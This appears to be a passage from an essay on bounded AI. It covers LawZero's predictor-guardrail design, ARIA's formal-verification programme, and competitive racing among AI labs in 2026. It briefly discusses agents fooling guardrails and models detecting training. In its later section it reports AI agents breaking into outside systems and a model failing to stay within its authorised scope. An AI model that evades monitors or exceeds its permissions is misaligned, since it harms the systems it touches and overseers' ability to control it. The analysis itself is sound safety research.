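A simpler result does not depend on the second premise. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the honest posterior, and deploying the predictor behind the guardrail becomes as safe as deploying the posterior behind it. But real training runs have limited computation, and the result still assumes that deploying the posterior this way would be safe.

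### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden aims, but not the danger that a person deliberately misuses its honest answers. This gap matters more here than for most bounded systems because LawZero does not restrict the predictor's knowledge. A predictor that understands viruses well enough to help a vaccine researcher could also help an attacker. The guardrail could withhold such an answer, but only if it detected the danger from the question and its context.

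The theorem doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes either. It also doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal, since it measures harm by the posterior and not by the truth. Bengio and colleagues also set aside hostile queries, deliberately slanted data, several predictors interacting, and larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

Much of the design exists only as a list of requirements. The most important gap is in the labelling step, where the proposal specifies what the labels must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. The algorithm would have to process an enormous amount of text and recognise, for example, whether a number in a scientific paper is a measurement or somebody's claim about a measurement. If it labels a false claim as a fact, the predictor will treat that claim as true. To limit the damage, the proposal would label most sources as communication acts and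 flag suspicious observations. It also requires a training objective whose only minimum is the posterior, but leaves an efficient way of approximating the posterior to future work.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that accuracy is itself a goal, and a capable system pursuing it might seek more computing power or make the world simpler so that its forecasts came true. Bengio and colleagues reply that training uses a fixed dataset, so changing the world can't improve a predictor's score. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long-term plans harder to carry out. This seems a good answer to the worry that training would reward such behaviour, but it doesn't rule out a network acquiring aims by accident. For that case, they rely on the two premises about rarity and selection.

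Another objection is that the predictor might learn to estimate whether well-informed people would call a statement true, rather than whether it is true, because nearly all of its data outside mathematics and the sciences would record what people said. The two estimates would usually agree, but they would differ where people are commonly mistaken, and possibly where an AI's plan is too complicated for people to see the harm in it.

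Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact can explain many separate kinds of evidence, such as measurements, translations and arguments between rivals. A predictor that learned facts would therefore need fewer and simpler explanations than one that learned opinions. They call this an assumption that needs testing, and suggest asking the predictor both whether something is true and whether somebody would say so, then comparing its answers. It may be the assumption most worth testing early, because a guardrail that only repeats expert opinion would add little to existing guardrails.

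A network may also contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues hope that the Explainer will state much of this knowledge, because its statements have to contribute to accurate predictions and be consistent with one another. They admit that this is only a partial solution, since a network could encode beliefs that never appear in its statements.

### What LawZero has built and tested

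By late 2026 LawZero's main published result was the safety argument. Its *Research* page also lists one experimental study, which tested existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances is common in training, so the researchers discuss whether models might detect that they are being trained. If they can, that helps explain why LawZero wants a different kind of model. The study is not evidence that a Scientist AI would work.

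The rest is still at the planning stage. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that the organisation had about 40 staff at the time and had not settled on a product. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail for other companies' models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

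### Money from Canada and Germany

In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada.

That is a large increase over LawZero's launch funding. Be Giant puts the launch funding at $40 million from philanthropists, and The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* gives US$30 million, which is probably the same sum in another currency. The new funding also makes LawZero more dependent on governments, although it chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives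 $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

The commitment shows that two governments find the approach promising, but it is not evidence that the system works, and it is only weak evidence of commercial demand. The ministers emphasised technological sovereignty as well as safety, so they may value an AI system developed in Canada and Europe even if it never wins many customers elsewhere.

### Can a predictor compete with agents?

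Most companies that pay for an agent want it to do work, but the predictor only outputs probabilities. Bengio and colleagues answer that the overall system can still act, because the scaffold around the predictor could search databases or run software. The scaffold's goals would be written in code that people can audit, and the predictor would still have none. But they leave the design of such an agent to later work, and the scaffold may have to be very complicated to match agents that learn by trial and error. If developers trained the predictor itself by trial and error to catch up, the safety argument would no longer apply.

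A guardrail avoids direct competition, because LawZero could sell it to the people who use agents. There may well be demand for one. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI, and that a KPMG Canada researcher sees a widening gap in trust. LawZero's co-president, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin he would count it as a win if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.

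But the guardrail would have to compete with others, such as Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code, which already comes with the product. LawZero would need to show that its guardrail catches more harmful actions without too many false alarms or delays. The guardrail would also have to understand a frontier agent's work nearly as well as the agent does in order to predict the effects of the agent's actions. A less capable predictor would make more mistakes, or be uncertain so often that it blocked useful work.

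Matching frontier models could be expensive because, according to Bengio and colleagues, the predictor should not start from an existing language model. Labelling the data would add to the cost. They expect the predictor to perform as well as a language model trained with the same data and computation, but have not tested this. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right, the system could be less useful because it withholds some answers.

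LawZero would also go beyond its safety argument if it sold a guardrail for other companies' agents, because the argument excludes larger agentic systems and hostile queries. At best, the argument would give a customer reason to think that the guardrail has no aims of its own and won't collude with the agent it monitors. Separate tests would be needed to find out whether the agent could fool the guardrail.

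## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme and mathematical proof

Tests can't show that an agent will never fool its guardrail, even when they find no failures, so some researchers want to replace testing with mathematical proof wherever they can. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began in 2024, planning to do this for AI that controls physical systems such as electricity grids. By May 2026 it had shifted its focus mainly to software security.

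### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the approach behind the programme. They point out that OpenAI's testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. For safety-critical AI, they want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee, which has three parts:

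1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and how uncertain that description is.
2. A safety specification defines, in terms of the world model, which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier checks that the AI meets the specification in the world model, and issues a certificate that other people can check.

For an AI that runs a power grid, the world model would describe how power stations and demand respond to the AI's commands. The specification might cap the chance of a blackout at one in a thousand per year. The certificate would prove that the AI keeps the risk under that cap in every situation the model allows.

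The certificate lets people use an AI that they neither trust nor understand. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, and humans can write a checker in a few hundred lines of code. A powerful and opaque AI can therefore search for the proof, and a false proof will fail the check. This is a form of confinement that lets the AI's outputs take effect only if they pass, without limiting what the AI knows.

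Dalrymple and colleagues also accept guarantees weaker than mathematical proof. They grade verifiers from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the tester knows how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. The approaches they cover include an earlier version of Bengio's proposal for LawZero, which relies on estimated probabilities.

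### Proving something about a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of over two gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that take up less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

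Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs vary continuously, so infinitely many situations lie between any two tests. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of the system that hold across all these situations.

The difficulty comes from the network's nodes. Each node calculates max(0, *x*), so it is either on and passes its input along, or off and outputs zero. If we know which nodes are on, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But each network has 300 such nodes, so there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) possible combinations of on and off.

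A network with two nodes shows how a proof works. Suppose it calculates

$$y = \max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$$

and we want to prove that an input of at most 1 never gives an output above 1. We look for a counterexample. If *x* is zero or more, the second node is off and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first node is off and *y* is again equal to *x*, which is below zero. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the claim holds for infinitely many inputs after we have checked two cases.

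Katz and colleagues wrote a program, also called Reluplex, that searches for counterexamples in this way but skips most of the cases. It starts from a guess that may break the on-off rule at some nodes, then repairs those nodes one at a time. It checks a node's two cases separately only if repeated repairs fail.

One of the properties they proved concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In this situation "clear of conflict" must never get the best score. The exact conditions are

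$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

where *ρ* is the distance in feet, *θ* is the direction of the intruder in radians (zero is dead ahead), *ψ* is its relative heading (π is head-on), and the speeds are in feet per second. Reluplex found no counterexample in any of the 42 networks it checked, after just under eight hours of computation in total.

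The result covers every input in that range, which no set of tests could do. But in that range the aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn of three degrees per second would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. The proof therefore shows that the network recommends a turn when it is already too late for a turn to help. A network that gave the all-clear here would be badly broken, so the result is useful, but it is very weak evidence that the system prevents collisions.

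For two of the ten properties, Reluplex ran out of time on at least one network. For a third, it found that a network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. A fourth property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but on reflection the researchers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the specification. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, so its answers were not strictly guaranteed, and it did not yet produce certificates that another program could check.

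### From the network to the aircraft

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether aircraft that follow the advice actually avoid each other. This required a world model, which they built on favourable assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys every advisory instantly, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed.

They started from every possible near-collision and worked backwards one second at a time, looking for a path that began outside the system's range of 60,760 feet. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid to keep the number of cases finite. When the rounded system failed, they made the grid finer, until they found cases in which the original networks also allowed a collision.

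| | Katz and colleagues | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|
| World model | None | Equations of motion for two aircraft, under ideal conditions |
| Specification | No all-clear when an intruder is close and head-on | The aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally at the same height |
| Result | Holds for all 42 networks checked | Fails |

Both results can be true of the same networks because they address different questions. Hyland and colleagues warn that a guarantee for one part of a modular agent may not hold for the whole, and the same applies here. Bak and Tran could guarantee safety for the rounded system only by restricting the aircraft's own speed, much as a regulator restricts the roads a driverless taxi can use. They studied an early prototype, so their finding doesn't show that the finished ACAS Xu is unsafe.

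Scale is another limitation. Each of these networks has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, and even a small language model has tens of thousands of times as many. Reluplex was a large advance on earlier tools, but the worst-case difficulty of verification rises very steeply with network size. Nine years after Reluplex, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a paper on verifying the kind of network often used for images, still cites the ACAS Xu networks as the sign that the technique has potential for real-world use.

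### The plan for physical systems

ARIA's original plan, set out in the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps it within agreed specifications. General models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and would search for the proofs. Rather than having to verify a whole frontier model, developers would prune or otherwise adapt a general model into a controller that was easier to verify. A more cautious backup controller would take over whenever verification failed.

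David "davidad" Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to refute three sceptical claims: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that an AI that met such a specification could not compete economically, and that nobody would use it. Possible demonstrations included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and running mobile phone networks. He looked for problems where experts already understood the science and the difficulty came from the number of interacting parts. At least one demonstration had to improve on existing operations in both performance and robustness, in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

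If this worked, Dalrymple hoped that governments and companies would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his simplified model of their choices, agreement becomes rational if the necessary research takes less than 15 years and delivers more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. He put the current perception at about 30 years and 3%. The 5% threshold assumes that the other players accept the same restriction. A company deciding alone, with competitors free to use unconstrained AI, would presumably want far more than 5% of the value.

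### Why ARIA changed course

The £59 million programme had set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, but it stopped the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable to him, because general models would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities "by default". He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select nobody, and he quickly agreed when the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

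ARIA then cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications, although projects from the first round could continue to their planned end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives a further reason. The demonstrations were supposed to offer a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat interface. That plan depended on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, because a gatekeeper offers no protection from a model that people can run without it. ARIA concluded that events had ruled out this possibility.

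Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The £18 million has gone to verification tools instead. She starts from the premise that AI agents write software much faster than people can check it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

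Ammann wants tools that let many agents work in parallel on models, specifications and proofs, with software that checks each proof before accepting the theorem. People would focus on the specifications and assumptions, because the software can't verify that those are right. The first application is cybersecurity. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

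The current funding call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build security-critical software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they produce. Energy grids and other physical systems remain a later ambition. One existing project is building mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains with industrial partners. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

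### A proof is only as good as its model

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof applies to a model of the world, and the model may be wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by contributors to the original proposal, quotes the critic Andrew Dickson on the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers could guarantee that its software was free of certain bugs, but not that the lander would land safely, or even that the software would keep working if a transistor was defective.

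Supporters argue that an imprecise model can still be reliable if it errs on the side of caution. Suppose the model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that prediction is correct, a proof that holds for every temperature below 50 also holds for the actual temperature. A monitor can compare the model with incoming measurements and switch to a backup controller when they disagree. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could recover the system over the next few steps.

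This is a good answer for a system that changes slowly and has a safe state to fall back on. It is less convincing for a taxi on a freeway, where the monitor might miss the closed lane for the same reason the driving software did. And if the world model is so cautious that it allows for any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment, a car that satisfies the proof may hardly be able to move. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. That goes too far for well-understood machinery, but may be right for settings full of people.

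Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model being right and the monitor checks whether it is. The same commenter overlooks this in saying that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in the model add up. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

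$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an *ε* of one in a thousand, this is 99% for ten steps, 90% for a hundred and only 37% for a thousand. A system that makes a decision every second reaches a thousand steps in 17 minutes. (An error in the model need not cause harm, so the real risk may be much lower.)

Someone also has to estimate *ε*, most naturally by comparing the model with reality. By the rule of three from the driverless car evidence, it would take about 3,000 independent steps without an error to justify a figure of one in a thousand. Proof therefore moves much of the testing from the AI to the world model. This can still save considerable work, since developers could reuse a well-tested model for each new AI, while ordinary safety tests have to start again.

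Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because a safety proof needs a model that people can audit and that covers every important way things could go wrong, while a dangerous AI only needs a model good enough for its own plan, even if nobody else understands it.

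### Where the specification is easier

Many valuable domains don't need a model of society or the human body. For example, an AI might translate an old program from one programming language into another. The specification can require the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain kinds of security flaw. The old program already provides most of this specification.

There is also practical evidence for software. HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, put formally verified components into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and they withstood sustained cyberattacks. The obstacle was the amount of skilled work each proof required, which AI might reduce.

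Software still runs on physical machines, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the hardware. ARIA is therefore wise to have a separate team attack its verified software. The specification can also be incomplete. Another of the paper's examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Like a filter on training data, the proof would cover only the pathogens its designers had listed.

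### Building bounds while general models improve

ARIA abandoned its original plan because it expected general models to make one part of the work unnecessary and had lost confidence in the strategy behind another, not because a proof had failed. The three sceptical claims about physical systems remain open, because the change of plan doesn't show that they are true and nobody has refuted them with the kind of working deployment that Dalrymple wanted.

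Some kinds of bounded system seem more likely to last than others. A specialised model for writing proofs loses most of its value once a general model writes them better, but a proof checker becomes more valuable as models improve, because there are more proofs to check and the checker remains just as strict. Much the same should be true of other limits that don't depend on the confined system being weak.

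The specification is the weak point in this argument. A more capable agent may also be better at satisfying the letter of a specification while violating its purpose, and the proof is of no use until people notice the mismatch. Ammann lists as open questions how far the programme can rely on AI agents and whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

The programme's purpose has changed as well. A verified firewall is ordinary software, even if a general model wrote it, and it protects a water company whether or not the attacker's AI has limits. ARIA can pursue this without persuading any rival country or company to accept a gatekeeper, so the new plan is much easier to carry out than the old one. But a successful firewall would not bound the most capable AI systems.

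## Frontier laboratories under competitive pressure

ARIA dropped its plan for gatekeepers partly because it doubted that others would agree to use them. Any company that bounds its own systems faces a similar problem. If a limit makes a product slower or less useful, a rival can drop the limit and take the customers. The frontier laboratories, which build the most capable general models, partly tested this in 2026, when they announced several limits on themselves and removed at least one.

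### Why agents tend to displace tools

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will abandon AI that only advises in favour of AI that acts. His first reason is economic. When a person has to check the work, that person limits how fast the whole process can go. If checking takes a share *h* of the original time and AI makes everything else *k* times faster, the overall gain is

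$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

which can never exceed 1/*h*.

Suppose a job takes ten hours, including one hour of human review. If AI makes the other nine hours of work 100 times faster, the job takes about 65 minutes, and the review accounts for 60 of them. Skipping the review would have saved a tenth of the time before AI, but would now save more than nine-tenths. The same confinement rule therefore takes up a larger share of the job's time as the confined system improves.

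People can also become worse than useless as overseers. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a person plays with a program's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and when to look something up. It can also do whatever a tool does, by declining to act. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

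This second argument is much stronger against pure tools than against bounded AI. Many of the choices on Gwern's list, such as which parts of an input to focus on, happen inside the computer, so a limit on outside effects does not restrict them. Bagiński also allows systems to act within their domain. Language models acquire much of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, which involves no action in the world.

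These replies do not refute the economic argument. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to remain. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also explains that laboratories make their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Many Claude Code users switch off permission checks, which is evidence of that demand.

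### A race in which caution costs the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams.

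Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases the cut adds a risk *ε* of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

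If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses total safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With *μ* set to 1, it comes out as follows:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the number of competitors and the enmity between them increase. Less obviously, it also becomes more dangerous when teams know their own capabilities or each other's. With two teams at full enmity and *μ* = 1, either kind of knowledge raises the risk from 50% to 67%.

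Today's laboratories are closest to the last case, because they publish benchmark scores. In that case the leading team's safety depends on its lead, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

$$s - \Delta \le s(1-e), \quad\text{or}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

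A leader can afford only as much caution as its lead covers.

The model has one race and one prize, whereas real laboratories release a new AI system every few months. It leaves out customers, so it does not show whether they would punish a reckless firm. It also assumes that every precaution slows development, although some precautions make a product better. Still, it explains how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can make one likely.

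### Two firms and a penalty

A simpler game isolates the decision to loosen limits. Two firms sell similar AI systems, and each decides whether to keep its system confined or loosen its limits. The table shows one firm's profit in invented numbers.

| | Rival confines | Rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Firm confines | 10 | 4 |
| Firm loosens | 13 | 7 |

The firm earns 3 more by loosening its limits, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both loosen and each earns 7. Each would have earned 10 if both had kept their limits. The table doesn't include harm to anyone else.

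A penalty above 3 for loosening makes confining the better choice. If the penalty is 4, a firm that loosens earns 9 beside a confined rival and 3 beside a loosened one, which is less than it would earn by confining in either case. A reward above 3 for confining would work equally well. But a firm will discount a penalty it may escape, so if regulators catch only one in five firms that loosen, the penalty has to exceed 15.

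Firms that compete repeatedly might manage without a regulator. Suppose each firm confines until the other loosens, then loosens for good. Loosening earns 13 once and 7 in every later round, while confining earns 10 each time. If a firm gives each round a weight *δ* relative to the round before, it will confine when

$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \ge 13 + \frac{7\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which works out as *δ* ≥ ½. The firms therefore don't need to be especially patient. They do need to see whether the other has loosened, and they need to expect further rounds. A laboratory that thinks it is about to gain a decisive lead may expect none.

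Losing customers is a penalty too, but only if the customers have a safer firm to go to. Suppose a firm that loosens loses customers worth 4 if its rival is confined, and none if its rival has also loosened. The firm then prefers to confine if its rival is confined (10 against 9), but still prefers to loosen if its rival has loosened (7 against 4). Customers' trust can therefore keep two confined firms confined, but it gives neither firm a reason to confine first once both have loosened.

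### What the laboratories did in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the racing model predicts for a leader whose rivals are near. The pledge was voluntary, so Anthropic could withdraw it without legal penalty.

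Over the following months, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems, and these breaches prompted most of the later restraint. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the moment to the yellow flag in a motor race, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, though he admitted the comparison was imperfect because the laboratories had no formal agreement to slow down.

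In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models it classified as "Critical" for cyber risk. It limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This kind of limit is relatively easy to keep under competition, because most customers would not have used the restricted functions and the company can still sell them everything else. However, the limit applies only to access, and the model still has the ability. OpenAI also planned to widen access and relax some safeguards later.

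On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow down. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that outsiders can verify its promises.
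2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. In the game, this step would let each firm see whether the others had loosened their limits.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom but argued that the industry should not regulate itself. He pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. This is a reason to distrust voluntary pacing, but not the evaluators, who would be there so that nobody has to rely on the company's own claims.

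OpenAI paused again later in September, this time stopping training and evaluation of most of its capable models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* described the competitive disadvantage as real. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model that exceeds its permissions is also a poor product, so the decision may have set OpenAI back less than it seems.

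At the end of the month six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so in the two-firm game it adds no penalty beyond embarrassment. Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

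### After October

Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases mean that rivals were gaining ground while others held back, though a release does not in itself breach any limit, and Google may have tested all four thoroughly.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had moved pre-training of its next model, the longest and most expensive stage, from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the aim was to improve safety and security, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. It is therefore better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which followed problems. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because leading American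 laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would be half of a three-month gap.

UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that smaller research runs continue during the delay and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' capabilities to work such as alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are to follow.

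Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He calls the shorter period an experiment and may lengthen it, which could partly explain the gap. But the two-firm game would also lead us to expect this gap from a company that will accept a short delay alone and a longer one only if its rivals must accept it too.

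A few hours later, OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise in stages, and a company would have to show that it had safeguards for each stage before entering it. UA.News points out that OpenAI did not specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The laboratories gave up something real in these decisions, so their restraint was more than publicity. But each company set its own limit and could lift it alone. The limits also mostly concern when a model is released and who may use it. They don't confine the model to a domain or keep it weak in dangerous ones, so a laboratory can follow all of them and still build unbounded AI. Bagiński wrote in 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were not interested in making systems safe by bounding them, and nothing the three companies did in 2026 clearly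 contradicts him.

### Whether limits can pay

Developers benefit most reliably from limiting their systems in markets that an unbounded rival cannot enter. A company needs a permit to carry passengers in a driverless car in California, and the maker of the retinal screening system needed federal authorisation to sell it. Any firm that loosens its limits beyond what the regulator allows risks losing the whole market, a much larger penalty than the 3 in the game. Developers of general models mostly avoid this pressure, since they do not need a licence for each thing a model might do. Governments can also remove the barrier, as Utah did for prescription renewals.

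The evidence about customers' trust is mixed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts good staff and customers until its rivals copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He bases this on his own experience and gives no figures. But Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the promises to slow down worried some companies that buy these models. A start-up whose product depends on the next model may well prefer a supplier that isn't planning to slow down.

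Amodei also acknowledges that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the strategy on this ground in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's example encourages others to copy its safety practices but also to race towards superintelligence. If the practices are inadequate, as he believes, their spread does not make up for the added racing.

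Investors did not obviously object to the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public. But on the same day a broker issued its first rating of the company, a favourable one, and the company joined an MSCI share index, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of pacing. UA.News also quotes the journalist Reed Albergotti, who thinks slower progress suits the laboratories because each new model costs more than the last. If he is right, a pause is partly a way to save money and may not last once waiting becomes expensive.

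Public money can support alternatives such as LawZero, but on a much smaller scale. The C$300 million that Canada and Germany offered is less than half a per cent of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public. That can pay for research into safer designs, but it is too little to change what the largest companies find profitable.

### Compute caps, liability and safety standards

Anthony Aguirre and the physicist Max Tegmark want governments to change the incentives directly. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which Bagiński quotes, proposes letting companies develop tool AI at full speed as long as it meets national safety standards. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, adds caps on computation to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre expects companies to respond by making smaller systems better and more specialised. He also wants security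 mechanisms built into chips, strict limits on what developers may release publicly, and liability for developers whose systems impersonate people.

Regulators can check a cap on computation by counting chips, whereas capability is hard to measure. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

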